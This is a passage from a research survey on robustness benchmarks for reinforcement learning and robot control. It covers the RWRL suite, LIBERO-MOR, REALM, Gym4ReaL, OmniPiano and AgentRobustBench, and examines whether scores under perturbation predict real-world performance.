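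The 22 perturbations affect the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its actions, or the objects around it. Each is applied separately, at three levels of severity. Every perturbed episode is paired with a clean one that has the same task and starting conditions. With five seeds per task, each policy runs 200 clean and 13,200 perturbed episodes.

| Policy | Clean success | Perturbed success | Retention |
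|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA perform equally well on the clean tasks, but their average scores under perturbation differ by almost eight points. That average weights all 22 perturbations equally, and ten of them affect the images, so the ranking might be different for a robot in a well-lit factory with a slow network.

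Chen, Li and colleagues change only one thing at a time, so they can connect each loss in performance to a cause. These five perturbations were among the most harmful.

| Perturbation | Mean retention | Range across the seven policies |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Noise in the gripper's reported position and angle | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
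| Delayed actions | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |

Delaying actions by one, three or five steps hurt every policy, and at five steps the policies retained only 16 to 45 percent of their clean success. Dropping up to a fifth of the actions hurt every policy less than delay did, with a mean retention of 70 percent, probably because the next action can make up for a dropped one, while a constant delay makes every movement late.

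Changes in the mass and friction of objects also did relatively little damage, again with about 70 percent retention. Physics mattered most in the hopper results, but those tests changed the hopper's own body. Here the robot stays the same and only the objects it handles become heavier or more slippery, by a factor of two at most. Any ranking of perturbations depends on what the designer varied and how far.

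The severity levels need the same care, because they can change the type of fault as well as its frequency. In the test where the robot's readings of its own position go missing, the mildest level simulates a stuck sensor by repeating the previous value with a probability of 10 percent. The two higher levels simulate dropped readings by replacing them with zeros, and the highest does so at every step. At that level, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA retained 7 percent or less, while the other four policies changed little from their results at the milder levels. Part of the collapse may therefore come from the switch to zeros rather than from the larger number of missing readings.

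LIBERO-MOR can't show how perturbations interact, and Chen, Li and colleagues leave combinations for later work. It also can't show which failures more training would fix. OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every time a single irrelevant clause was added to the original instruction, while the other five policies retained about 60 to 73 percent. Fine-tuning the two weak policies on a few such instructions would show whether they are unable to pick out the real task or were just never trained on instructions in that form.

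## Whether a good score predicts success on a real system

Nearly all the scores so far come from simulators, but the RWRL suite is meant to help people control real systems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that a learner able to tackle their combined challenge "would be a good candidate for many real-world systems". That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The nine challenges are what keeps reinforcement learning out of real systems.
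2. The suite's simulated versions resemble the real difficulties.
3. An agent that copes with the simulated versions together will also cope with the real ones.

### Where the nine challenges come from

The list comes from the experience of Dulac-Arnold and his colleagues and collaborators in applying reinforcement learning to real systems. They illustrate it with a robot arm, a program that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, and a recommender system. Delays, partial observability, competing objectives and learning from logs come up in all three examples, but large sets of actions only in the recommender. The list is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of failed projects and their causes, so it can't show which obstacles matter most.

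An older list, from Hester and Stone's 2013 work on the robot vehicle, gives it some support. The list has four obstacles for robots, all of which are among the nine: few samples, large state and action spaces, delays, and the need to act in real time. But Todd Hester is an author of both papers, so the agreement is not independent. The older list also doesn't include constraints, changing physics or faulty sensors.

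Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that obstacles outside the nine challenges also hold back real applications. These include dividing up limited computing power, designing tools for people who know little about reinforcement learning, and recognising which problems suit it. An agent that solves all nine challenges might therefore still go unused.

Some robots have also learned useful skills before anyone solved the nine challenges, which evidently make reinforcement learning on hardware harder but don't always prevent it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite two examples from 2018. Mahmood and colleagues benchmarked four off-the-shelf algorithms on several commercially available robots, and a system called QT-Opt learned to grasp unfamiliar objects from camera images.

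### Evidence from commercial cooling

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The agent saved about 13 percent of the energy at one site and 9 percent at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the sites were a mixed-use commercial building and a university campus.

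The survey also reports that the agent recommended target values for the buildings' existing controllers to track. It first ruled out actions that might be unsafe, then usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. If it ruled out every action, it handed control back to the building's ordinary operating procedure.

The difficulties listed in the abstract of the cooling paper include evaluation, learning from offline data and constraint satisfaction. The last two are also on the list of nine, which supports the claim that the list describes real obstacles. However, the combined challenge has no constraints, and in its standard form the agent learns by trial and error rather than from logs. A high score on it would therefore be little evidence that an agent can handle either problem.

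The list does not include evaluation. An experimenter can run two controllers under identical conditions in a simulator, but not in a real building, where the weather and the occupants' behavior change between runs.

This evidence is also limited because Mankowitz is an author of both the cooling paper and the RWRL papers, so it comes partly from the same group. The survey describes the trials as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller used it.

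Unlike the agents in the combined challenge, the cooling agent could hand over control when it found no safe action, so it didn't need to handle every situation itself. Its success therefore depended partly on the equipment and procedures around it, which a benchmark that tests the agent alone can't measure.

### How closely the simulated faults match real ones

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose the severity of the Easy, Medium and Hard levels by analysing how the perturbations affected their two algorithms, not by measuring real machines. If D4PG had tolerated more noise, the Hard level would presumably be noisier, even though the noise in real sensors would be the same.

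This is a sensible way to make a benchmark that is neither trivial nor impossible, but "Hard" then means hard for D4PG and DMPO, and how it relates to any particular machine is unknown. If a robot's controller acts every 10 milliseconds and an engineer measures 45 milliseconds between a command and the resulting movement, the delay is 4.5 steps, which is between Easy and Medium. For a building controller that acts every five minutes, the nine-step delay at Hard would be 45 minutes.

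The form of the faults matters as well as their size. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention that a robot's sensors and motors cause delays of varying length, but the suite's delay setting is one fixed whole number. An agent can learn to compensate for a constant delay in a way that fails when the delay varies.

Sensors fail independently in the suite, whereas on a real robot several may share a cable or a power supply and fail together. At the Medium setting, each of the walker's 18 readings is missing about 20 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all 18 are missing at once on about one step in four trillion. If all 18 fail together because they share a power supply, the agent gets no readings on about one step in five and all 18 on the rest.

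Independent failures are harder than a blackout in that the agent almost never gets a complete observation, but easier in that it always gets some readings. An agent can do well in the suite by inferring a missing reading from the others. During a blackout, it would have to remember the last observation and predict what has happened since.

The suite also makes constraints clearer than they usually are by showing the agent at each step which limits the body satisfies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that on real systems people often take safety constraints for granted and never write them down, and that violations are likely to be rare in the logs. An agent may therefore break a limit that nobody specified, even if it respects all the specified ones.

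Other researchers start from the machine. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, built a simulator for testing vision-language-action models on a robot arm, and fitted its physics to recordings of the real arm:

1. They reproduced the real robot's controller in the simulator.
2. They replayed three recorded movements on the simulated arm.
3. They measured the total squared difference between the real and simulated joint angles, Σᵢ Σₜ ‖qᵢₜ(real) − qᵢₜ(sim)‖², over all recordings i and time steps t.
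4. They adjusted 14 numbers, which describe friction and motor inertia in the seven joints, to make this difference small.

A good fit to only three recordings doesn't guarantee a good fit to faster movements or heavier loads, but each fitted value describes a property of a particular arm. The joint-damping ranges in the RWRL suite aren't based on a particular machine. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do cite work closer to hardware, a 2019 project by Ahn and colleagues that paired simple robot designs with simulators tuned to be physically realistic.

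### Checking simulated scores against hardware

An imperfect simulator can still predict which agent will do best on a real system. *Position* (2026) distinguishes between solving a simulator and using it as a proxy. The score is enough for researchers who only want to solve the simulated task, but those who use it as a proxy for performance elsewhere have to check that the two agree.

Researchers can test whether a good score predicts success on a real system by running the same policies on the test suite and the real system and comparing the results. In this invented example, three agents score between 0 and 1.

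| Agent | Simulator | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here r is 0.94, but a buyer who relied on the simulator would choose B, even though A is better on the hardware. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee the right choice between two similar agents.

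The mean maximum rank violation measures this kind of mistake. Among the pairs that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, it takes each agent's largest hardware gap, then averages these gaps over all agents. A and B are in the wrong order and 0.10 apart on the hardware, while C is ranked correctly and adds 0, so the average is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. A value of 0 means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

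Sedlacek and colleagues ran this check on nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, using three vision-language-action models, seven tasks and five perturbations that changed either the images or the movements required. Attempts earned partial credit for the stages they completed. For example, putting an object into a container has five stages (reach, grasp, lift, move close, place inside), so a robot that lifts the object and then drops it scores 0.6.

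Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, both overall and under each perturbation (p < 0.001 in every case). The simulated scores were also close to the real ones, and there were few serious ranking errors. In a separate test, Sedlacek and colleagues replayed one robot movement in real and simulated video and compared which parts of the images one model attended to. The similarity averaged 0.85 out of 1 over about 280 frames.

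The p-value is the least informative of these results because it is only evidence against zero correlation. With 800 independent pairs, a correlation of just 0.12 would also give p < 0.001. The points' closeness to the line of equal scores is much better evidence that the simulator is useful.

The ranking test is fairly easy to pass because three models give only three pairs to compare. In the main benchmark, which used about 4,000 simulated attempts per model, GR00T N1.5 scored far below π0 and π0-FAST. If GR00T N1.5 was also far behind in the laboratory, two of the three comparisons were easy to predict, and only the order of π0 and π0-FAST was a real test of the simulator.

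The result also can't be applied to the RWRL suite. None of REALM's 15 perturbations is a delay, a failed joint sensor or a worn motor. Its models also learned from recordings of real robots, while RWRL agents are trained and tested in the same simulator. Over 30 million training steps, an agent can learn movements that work only because of an error in the simulated physics. A model trained on real data has had no chance to learn such movements, so simulated scores may be more trustworthy for REALM's models than for agents trained in simulation.

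Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report no hardware results for their baselines. A small validation study could use a physical cart-pole. An experimenter would train a dozen different agents, score each on the nominal task, the perturbed task and the real cart, and then check whether the perturbed score predicts the real one better than the nominal score does. If it doesn't, the perturbations have made the task harder without improving its ability to predict performance on the real cart.

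There is some reason to expect scores on perturbed tasks to predict real-world success better than nominal scores do. D4PG and DMPO do equally well on the nominal cart-pole, so that score can't distinguish them, but their scores under perturbation could differ. SPiDR's evaluation includes both the RWRL suite and physical robots, but one algorithm is too few to show whether the two sets of results correlate.

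Even a good correlation between benchmark scores and real-world performance wouldn't show whether an agent could learn on the real system. At one action every five minutes, the 30 million training steps behind each RWRL score would take about 285 years. The combined challenge doesn't score agents higher for learning in fewer steps.

### Modelling the application itself

Another approach is to simulate jobs that someone might use an agent for. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) describe a suite of six such simulations in *Gym4ReaL*. They criticise the RWRL suite and similar ones for imitating some difficulties of real tasks in virtual environments without addressing real problems directly. In their experiments, they compared standard learning algorithms with simple rules.

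| Task | What the agent decides | Source of the data | Rules for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | How much water to release each day | Lake Como records, 1946–2010 | Random, mean or maximum release; average of recent demand | PPO earned more and avoided overflows much better |
| Elevator | Move up, move down or open the doors | Randomly generated passengers | Random; longest or shortest queue first | Q-learning and SARSA reduced waiting |
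| Home battery | How much power to store, use or trade | Italian household demand, solar output and prices | Random; battery first; grid only; half each | PPO made more profit, but results varied widely |
| Robot feeder | Where to grip a part, and which to pick first | Simulated images of real car-part shapes | Fixed grip point; random order | PPO did better at both |
| Currency trading | Bet on the euro, bet against it or stay out | Euro–dollar prices, 2019–2022 | Always bet on the euro; always bet against it | PPO and DQN did not consistently beat the rules |
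| Water network | Which of two pumps to run | Synthetic demand based on US households | Random; one fixed pump; switch at set tank levels | DQN supplied the network more reliably |

An operator would recognise the causes of the difficulties in these tasks. For instance, the battery controller must act before it knows the current hour's demand and solar output, so it uses the previous hour's values. In the RWRL suite's terms, this is a one-step observation delay on two readings. The delay is one hour because the data are hourly, not because of how an algorithm scored.

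The victories over simple rules are less impressive than they look, because some of the rules are very weak. One releases a random amount of water each day, which no water manager would do. A comparison with the human experts who managed Lake Como would have been much more relevant, and Salaorni and colleagues explain that the experts' decisions can be reconstructed from the lake's records. They suggest using these decisions to train agents by imitation, but the published comparison includes only the four rules in the table, so it doesn't show whether PPO would manage the lake better than the experts did.

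Their settings also list just one random seed for the dam, elevator, battery and water-network agents, compared with five for the robot feeder and six for trading. Three of the PPO trading seeds led to three clearly different policies, so a result from one seed can't show whether the same algorithm would succeed again.

A task with a realistic subject can still have unrealistic details. The simulated elevator starts and stops instantly, boarding takes no time, and the doors can open between floors. Salaorni and colleagues warn that strong performance in their suite doesn't guarantee strong performance in deployment, and they report no hardware trials that would test this. Their suite makes the second premise more plausible for six particular jobs, but the link between simulated and real scores remains as unverified as it is for the RWRL suite.

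### What a failure can show

Perturbed toy tasks are most useful for working out why an agent fails. Of the six Gym4ReaL tasks, Salaorni and colleagues classify only currency trading as partially observable and non-stationary, and it is also the only one where the agents didn't reliably beat simple rules. The cause could be the hidden information, the changing market or the small amount of signal in the prices. The trading task can't separate these causes because real prices contain all three.

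An experimenter can add a nine-step delay to the cart-pole task and change nothing else, so if the score collapses, the delay is responsible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say they simplified their setup for this reason, to allow methodical research.

Failure in simulation is also stronger evidence about a real system than success is. Conditions on the simulated cart-pole are almost ideal, with simple physics, a constant delay and unlimited practice. An agent that still can't handle a delay there is unlikely to handle the same delay on a machine that also has friction, loose cables and limited training. Success in simulation removes one reason to expect failure on the machine, but the agent could still fail because of the machine's other difficulties.

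Failure in simulation is a reason to reject an agent only if the simulated fault is no worse than the real one. An agent that fails under noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 may still work on a robot whose sensors are a hundred times more precise. The failure might also come from a part that is easy to replace, such as a network without memory, or occur in a situation where the real system would switch to a backup controller. An engineer should therefore measure the real machine first and adjust the suite's settings to match, instead of relying on the Easy, Medium and Hard presets.

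The two designs can also be combined. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote their perturbations as wrappers partly so that others could adapt them to new tasks, and the Gym4ReaL tasks share a standard programming interface. For example, an experimenter could freeze the water-level reading at the simulated Lake Como for ten days during a wet spring, change nothing else, and see which controllers let the lake overflow.

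## Whether the suites changed research practice

A test suite can be useful even if nobody has checked its scores against hardware, because it may lead researchers to test for problems they used to ignore. The RWRL suite's developers hoped for this. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted their modified humanoid task to drive research on real-world reinforcement learning, and in 2020 Google encouraged researchers to attempt the combined challenge.

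Researchers can cite the suite without running it, run one part with their own settings, or run the combined tasks as designed and compare their scores with the D4PG and DMPO baselines. The suite would have its greatest influence if it changed how researchers test agents in general, including researchers who never install it.

### Citations and an unchanged repository

A citation is weak evidence of influence because it can be a passing mention or a criticism. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which introduces a benchmark built from over a million recorded games of StarCraft II, cites the RWRL work as one of three offline benchmarks that are too small and synthetic to capture the real problem. Salaorni and colleagues summarise the suite as covering partial observability, delayed rewards and changing conditions, but don't mention its safety constraints, which later papers have used more than any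 other part. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference also held a workshop on real-world reinforcement learning in 2020, which shows interest in the subject but doesn't show that researchers used the suite.

The code is public, and its README, Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), describes it as a common platform for reproducible experiments. A record of the repository from 31 March 2025 lists 352 stars (bookmarks by other users), 29 forks (modifiable copies) and three open issues. Google planned to extend the suite to a more diverse set of bodies, but as of that record, the code had last changed on 11 August 2020, the day before Google's announcement. An undated tracker page, SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite*, lists 364 stars and no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days.

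A benchmark can stay in use without being updated. Fixed tasks keep scores comparable, and at least five papers from 2022 or later include experiments on the suite. But old code gets harder to install. One of the suite's example agents needs TensorFlow 1.15, and the examples look for a MuJoCo licence key. Safety Gym, OpenAI's older set of safety tasks, had a similar problem because it relied on a MuJoCo interface that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it on current software and added new robots and tasks.

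### What later papers ran

Seven later papers show more directly how researchers have used the suite. Four of them introduced the safe-learning algorithms MetaL, R3C, RAMU and SPiDR. *COptiDICE* (2022) presents an algorithm that learns from fixed logs to respect constraints. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) trains safe agents against changes in physics that average about 2 percent. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022), by Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, studies agents that explore a body's movements before they receive a task.

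| Work | Part of the suite used | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaL (2020) | Constraints on the four main tasks | None |
| R3C (2020) | One constraint and one changed physical parameter per task | None |
| *COptiDICE* | Constraints, with newly collected logs | None |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | Combined challenge, adapted to camera images | 6 of 12 |
| RAMU (2023) | One constraint per task, with changed physics in the tests | None |
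| *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* | Constraints, with changed physics in the tests | None |
| SPiDR (2025) | Safe learning when the simulator's physics is wrong | None |

Six of the seven papers deal with safety, and only Rajeswar and colleagues clearly used the suite's delays. The sample isn't a complete list of users, and at least two of the papers, on MetaL and R3C, share authors with the suite.

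The suite may have had its strongest influence on research into safety under changed physics. In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how a mismatch in physics affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints. The suite makes this easy to test because a user can set a constraint and a physical parameter together. The later papers on RAMU, optimal transport perturbations and SPiDR all used the suite to study versions of this problem. The researchers might have chosen the problem anyway, but the suite at least made it convenient to study.

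The suite didn't make results comparable across research groups, because each group chose its own settings. Mankowitz and colleagues used a safety coefficient of 0.3 throughout. Queeney and Benosman chose a value between 0.15 and 0.30 for each task, after comparing a standard safe algorithm with an unconstrained one to find constraints that were difficult but still allowed good performance. That is a reasonable experimental design, but the scores can't be compared with those for R3C. The paper on optimal transport perturbations comes closer to a shared test, because it allows the same 100 violating steps per episode as Queeney and Benosman did and includes RAMU in its comparison.

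Google's two main goals for the suite were flexibility and ease of use. The flexibility helps researchers study one problem closely, but it also makes two groups less likely to run the same test. The combined challenge was meant to give everyone fixed settings.

### The combined tasks from camera images

The combined challenge has 12 tasks, made up of four bodies at three difficulty levels each. Rajeswar and colleagues ran six of them, the walker and quadruped at Easy, Medium and Hard. They replaced the joint readings with camera images and left out the suite's sensor noise.

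Their agent learns in two stages:

1. It explores the unperturbed body without any reward for up to two million frames. From this experience it learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the effects of actions.
2. It then has 100,000 frames to learn to walk with the perturbations switched on.

Rajeswar and colleagues compared this agent with Dreamer agents trained from scratch on the perturbed tasks. Dreamer is the world-model algorithm their agent builds on. On the quadruped at Easy and Medium, their agent beat a Dreamer agent trained for one million frames and came fairly close to one trained for two million. On the walker at Easy, it performed close to both. They don't claim similar success at Hard.

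The agent therefore needed 10 to 20 times fewer frames of the perturbed task, but not less experience overall, since exploration could take another two million frames. This makes sense if exploration happens in a simulator and only the last stage happens on a real machine. The procedure falls between training under a perturbation from the start and testing a frozen policy, because the agent trains with the normal body first and then gets a short time to adjust to the altered one.

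The experiment could have helped explain the low scores of 2020. Dreamer's world model has a recurrent memory that takes in past actions, while the D4PG and DMPO baselines had no memory and didn't receive past actions. A comparison on the original tasks would have shown how much of the combined drop in score such an agent can recover. But Rajeswar and colleagues compared their agent only with versions of Dreamer, and their tasks lacked the sensor noise, so their scores aren't comparable with the published baselines.

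None of the seven papers reports a better score than those of D4PG and DMPO on the original combined tasks. Someone may have published one elsewhere, but it would be hard to find because the suite has no public leaderboard. Its README refers readers to a paper for the best scores.

### Data that reached a wider audience

Researchers can also use the combined challenge without running the simulator, because RL Unplugged includes recorded data from it. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, this collection draws on four suites: the RWRL suite, the Control Suite, a set of harder locomotion tasks and a set of Atari games. Researchers who use RL Unplugged may train only on the Atari games, so the collection's popularity is weak evidence of how widely the RWRL suite is used.

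The data also lacked the safety constraints that most of the sampled papers needed, because Google released logs of the combined challenge, which has none. When *COptiDICE* tested offline learning with constraints on the suite's tasks two years after the 2020 release, no standard dataset existed, so the team trained constrained DMPO agents and recorded their behaviour. If the release had included logs with constraint costs, later researchers could have compared their algorithms on the same data.

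### What roboticists already did

Many researchers now train or test with delays and noise, but they may not have gotten the idea from the RWRL suite. Tobin and colleagues published on domain randomization for robots in 2017. In 2018, Peng and colleagues applied it to robot dynamics, and Tan and colleagues simulated latency to train a walking robot. People who worked with hardware already knew about the difficulties that the suite's developers described.

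Later robotics papers still cite their own robots as the reason for these tests. *RealAnt* (2020) describes a low-cost four-legged robot tracked by a camera, and notes that inexpensive webcams cause delays. Before using the robot, its developers delayed the body's position and orientation readings in their own simulator. An agent that received a stack of recent observations coped with a delay of ten steps, or 500 milliseconds. Stacking observations also helped with noise.

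D4PG, which had no memory, struggled with a delay of nine steps. The bodies and algorithms differ, and only some of RealAnt's readings were delayed, but the result is further evidence that memory helps with delay.

*DeXtreme* (2022) trains a robot hand to turn a cube. It adds random delays to the cube's reported position and to the actions, plus an action latency that stays fixed for each episode, to prepare the policy for irregular timing in the robot's own software. It also adds noise to observations and actions:

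f(x) = x + δ + ε

where δ is a random error drawn once per episode and ε is a new random error at every step. The Gaussian noise in the RWRL suite corresponds to ε alone. If an agent averages many readings, ε largely cancels out but δ remains, like the error of a badly calibrated sensor. The developers found these randomisations critical to good performance on the real hand. Their noise model is thus more realistic than the suite's in this respect, and they had a robot on which to check it.

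Both projects came after the RWRL suite, so it could have influenced them. But each had a practical reason to simulate delays and noise even without it.

### Separate tests for delay, robustness and safety

The suite offered delays, faulty sensors, changing physics and constraints in one place, but researchers have largely continued to study these problems separately. Bouteiller and colleagues in 2020 and Lee and colleagues in 2025 tested their algorithms for random delays by adding delays to other simulated tasks. The suite's delays are fixed, so they would not have suited these tests.

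Robustness researchers also built their own suites. Zouitine and colleagues introduced *RRLS* in 2024 because robust reinforcement learning still lacked "a standardized set of benchmarks". They define robust reinforcement learning by its worst-case objective, whereas the main RWRL results are averages, so RWRL didn't fully meet their need. Robust Gymnasium followed in 2025, and RobustRLlib followed in 2026 with another protocol.

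In safety research, Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments. Their robots must reach goals, push boxes or run while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving obstacles, or while keeping below a speed limit. The tasks they describe penalise unsafe behaviour but don't add delays, sensor faults or changing physics. They credit Safety Gym as their inspiration. In reviewing earlier safety environments, they also mention AI Safety Gridworlds and safe-control-gym, but not the RWRL suite, although that suite had offered constraints since 2020.

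Some work does combine safety constraints with other difficulties. *safe-control-gym* (2021) provides both constraints and disturbances for simple robot tasks such as balancing a cart-pole. However, its developers address the two problems with different algorithms, using a safety layer for constraints and adversarial training for disturbances. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) studies whether safe agents stay within their limits when their observations are wrong, using cars, drones and four-legged robots from another public benchmark. Researchers interested in such combinations therefore didn't all use the RWRL suite.

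### Separate tracks for a piano-playing robot

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness tests in broader benchmarks and algorithm papers as "typically one-off", with protocols that depend on the task and method, which limits direct comparison. The paper supports this claim with examples, not a count, and developers of a new benchmark have a reason to emphasise the shortcomings of existing tests. But the RWRL papers used different settings, which fits the description.

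A researcher could sample 200 papers on simulated control from 2018 and 200 from 2025, then count how many report a score under a perturbation and how many use settings from another group. A rise from 10 to 20 percent would be almost three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to occur by chance. To attribute the rise to a particular suite, the researcher would also have to check where the settings came from.

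In OmniPiano, one to five simulated robot hands play the piano. Its 912 task settings fall into four tracks: 72 standard, 216 robust, 480 safe and 144 in which several agents share the hands. Xu and colleagues change one aspect of the task at a time so that they can trace a difference in performance to its cause. But this keeps the robust and safe tracks separate. Disturbing a hand's actions might make it play less accurately, strain its joints more or both, and the robust track measures only how well it plays.

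In the robust track, PPO was tested with disturbances to actions, observations, rewards, gravity, friction and starting hand positions, but not with delays. Disturbances to actions and starting hand positions lowered performance most, while those to gravity and friction generally mattered less.

They also combined perturbations on *Für Elise* with three hands. They started with observation noise, then added reward noise, action noise, changed gravity and changed hand positions, in that order. PPO's performance fell as they added perturbations. Without results for each perturbation alone on the same piece, this sequence doesn't show whether the perturbations interact.

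Xu and colleagues take their formal model of perturbations from Robust Gymnasium. They cite *RRLS* and RL Unplugged but not the RWRL suite. Shangding Gu is an author of both OmniPiano and Robust Gymnasium, so even this reuse is partly one group building on its own work.

### Perturbations for language agents

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that call outside software, such as a calendar or a flight search. It treats the task as a POMDP whose hidden state includes what the user really wants and whether each service is working. The model observes text and acts by choosing a tool and filling in its inputs.

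The benchmark applies 22 perturbations, one at a time, to 199 ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues group the perturbations by the part of the POMDP they affect. They tested 21 models. The last column shows the typical drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Part of the POMDP | Example | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A typing error in the request | Under 5 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 |
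| Reward | A misleading description of a tool's cost | About 40 |
| Transition | The first call to a tool times out | About 30 |

Larger models weren't reliably more robust. In the LoopTool family, the model with 32 billion parameters lost about 40 points to transition errors, compared with 30 for the one with 8 billion.

The categories don't exactly match those in the RWRL suite. A reward perturbation here changes text that the model reads before it chooses a tool, so it could also count as an observation perturbation, unlike a reward delay in the RWRL suite.

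The falls in accuracy may also be overstated or understated, because one of the five sources of requests supplies 51 of the 199 clean samples but none for the action and reward tests. If its requests are unusually hard or easy, their absence accounts for part of the measured change. This might help explain why one model appeared to do slightly better with confusing tools than without them.

The transition test gives full credit to a model that calls the correct tool again after an error. That makes sense after a timeout, but another of the errors is for invalid or expired login details. In a real system, retrying with the same details would fail again, and it would be better to tell the user.

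Zhou and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on requests with observation, action and reward perturbations. Its accuracy under perturbation was 46.3 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for a similar model trained on clean requests, and its accuracy on clean requests was almost the same. Transition errors lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the other model, even though it had never trained on them. The main difference was that it more often kept trying after an error. It failed to make another call about 240 times, compared with 380 for the other model, but it made about 34 more wrong calls.

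Like the RWRL suite, this benchmark applies separate, controlled perturbations, but Zhou and colleagues credit domain randomization in robotics for the approach. They don't cite the RWRL suite, *RRLS* or Robust Gymnasium, so the resemblance is not evidence that those suites influenced them.

They also linked each perturbation to a reported software fault or a published study, whereas the RWRL developers, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, set their difficulty levels by what D4PG and DMPO could tolerate. Unlike the RWRL developers, they opened a public leaderboard that scores uploaded results with the same program they used themselves, so later improvements on their baselines will be easy to find.
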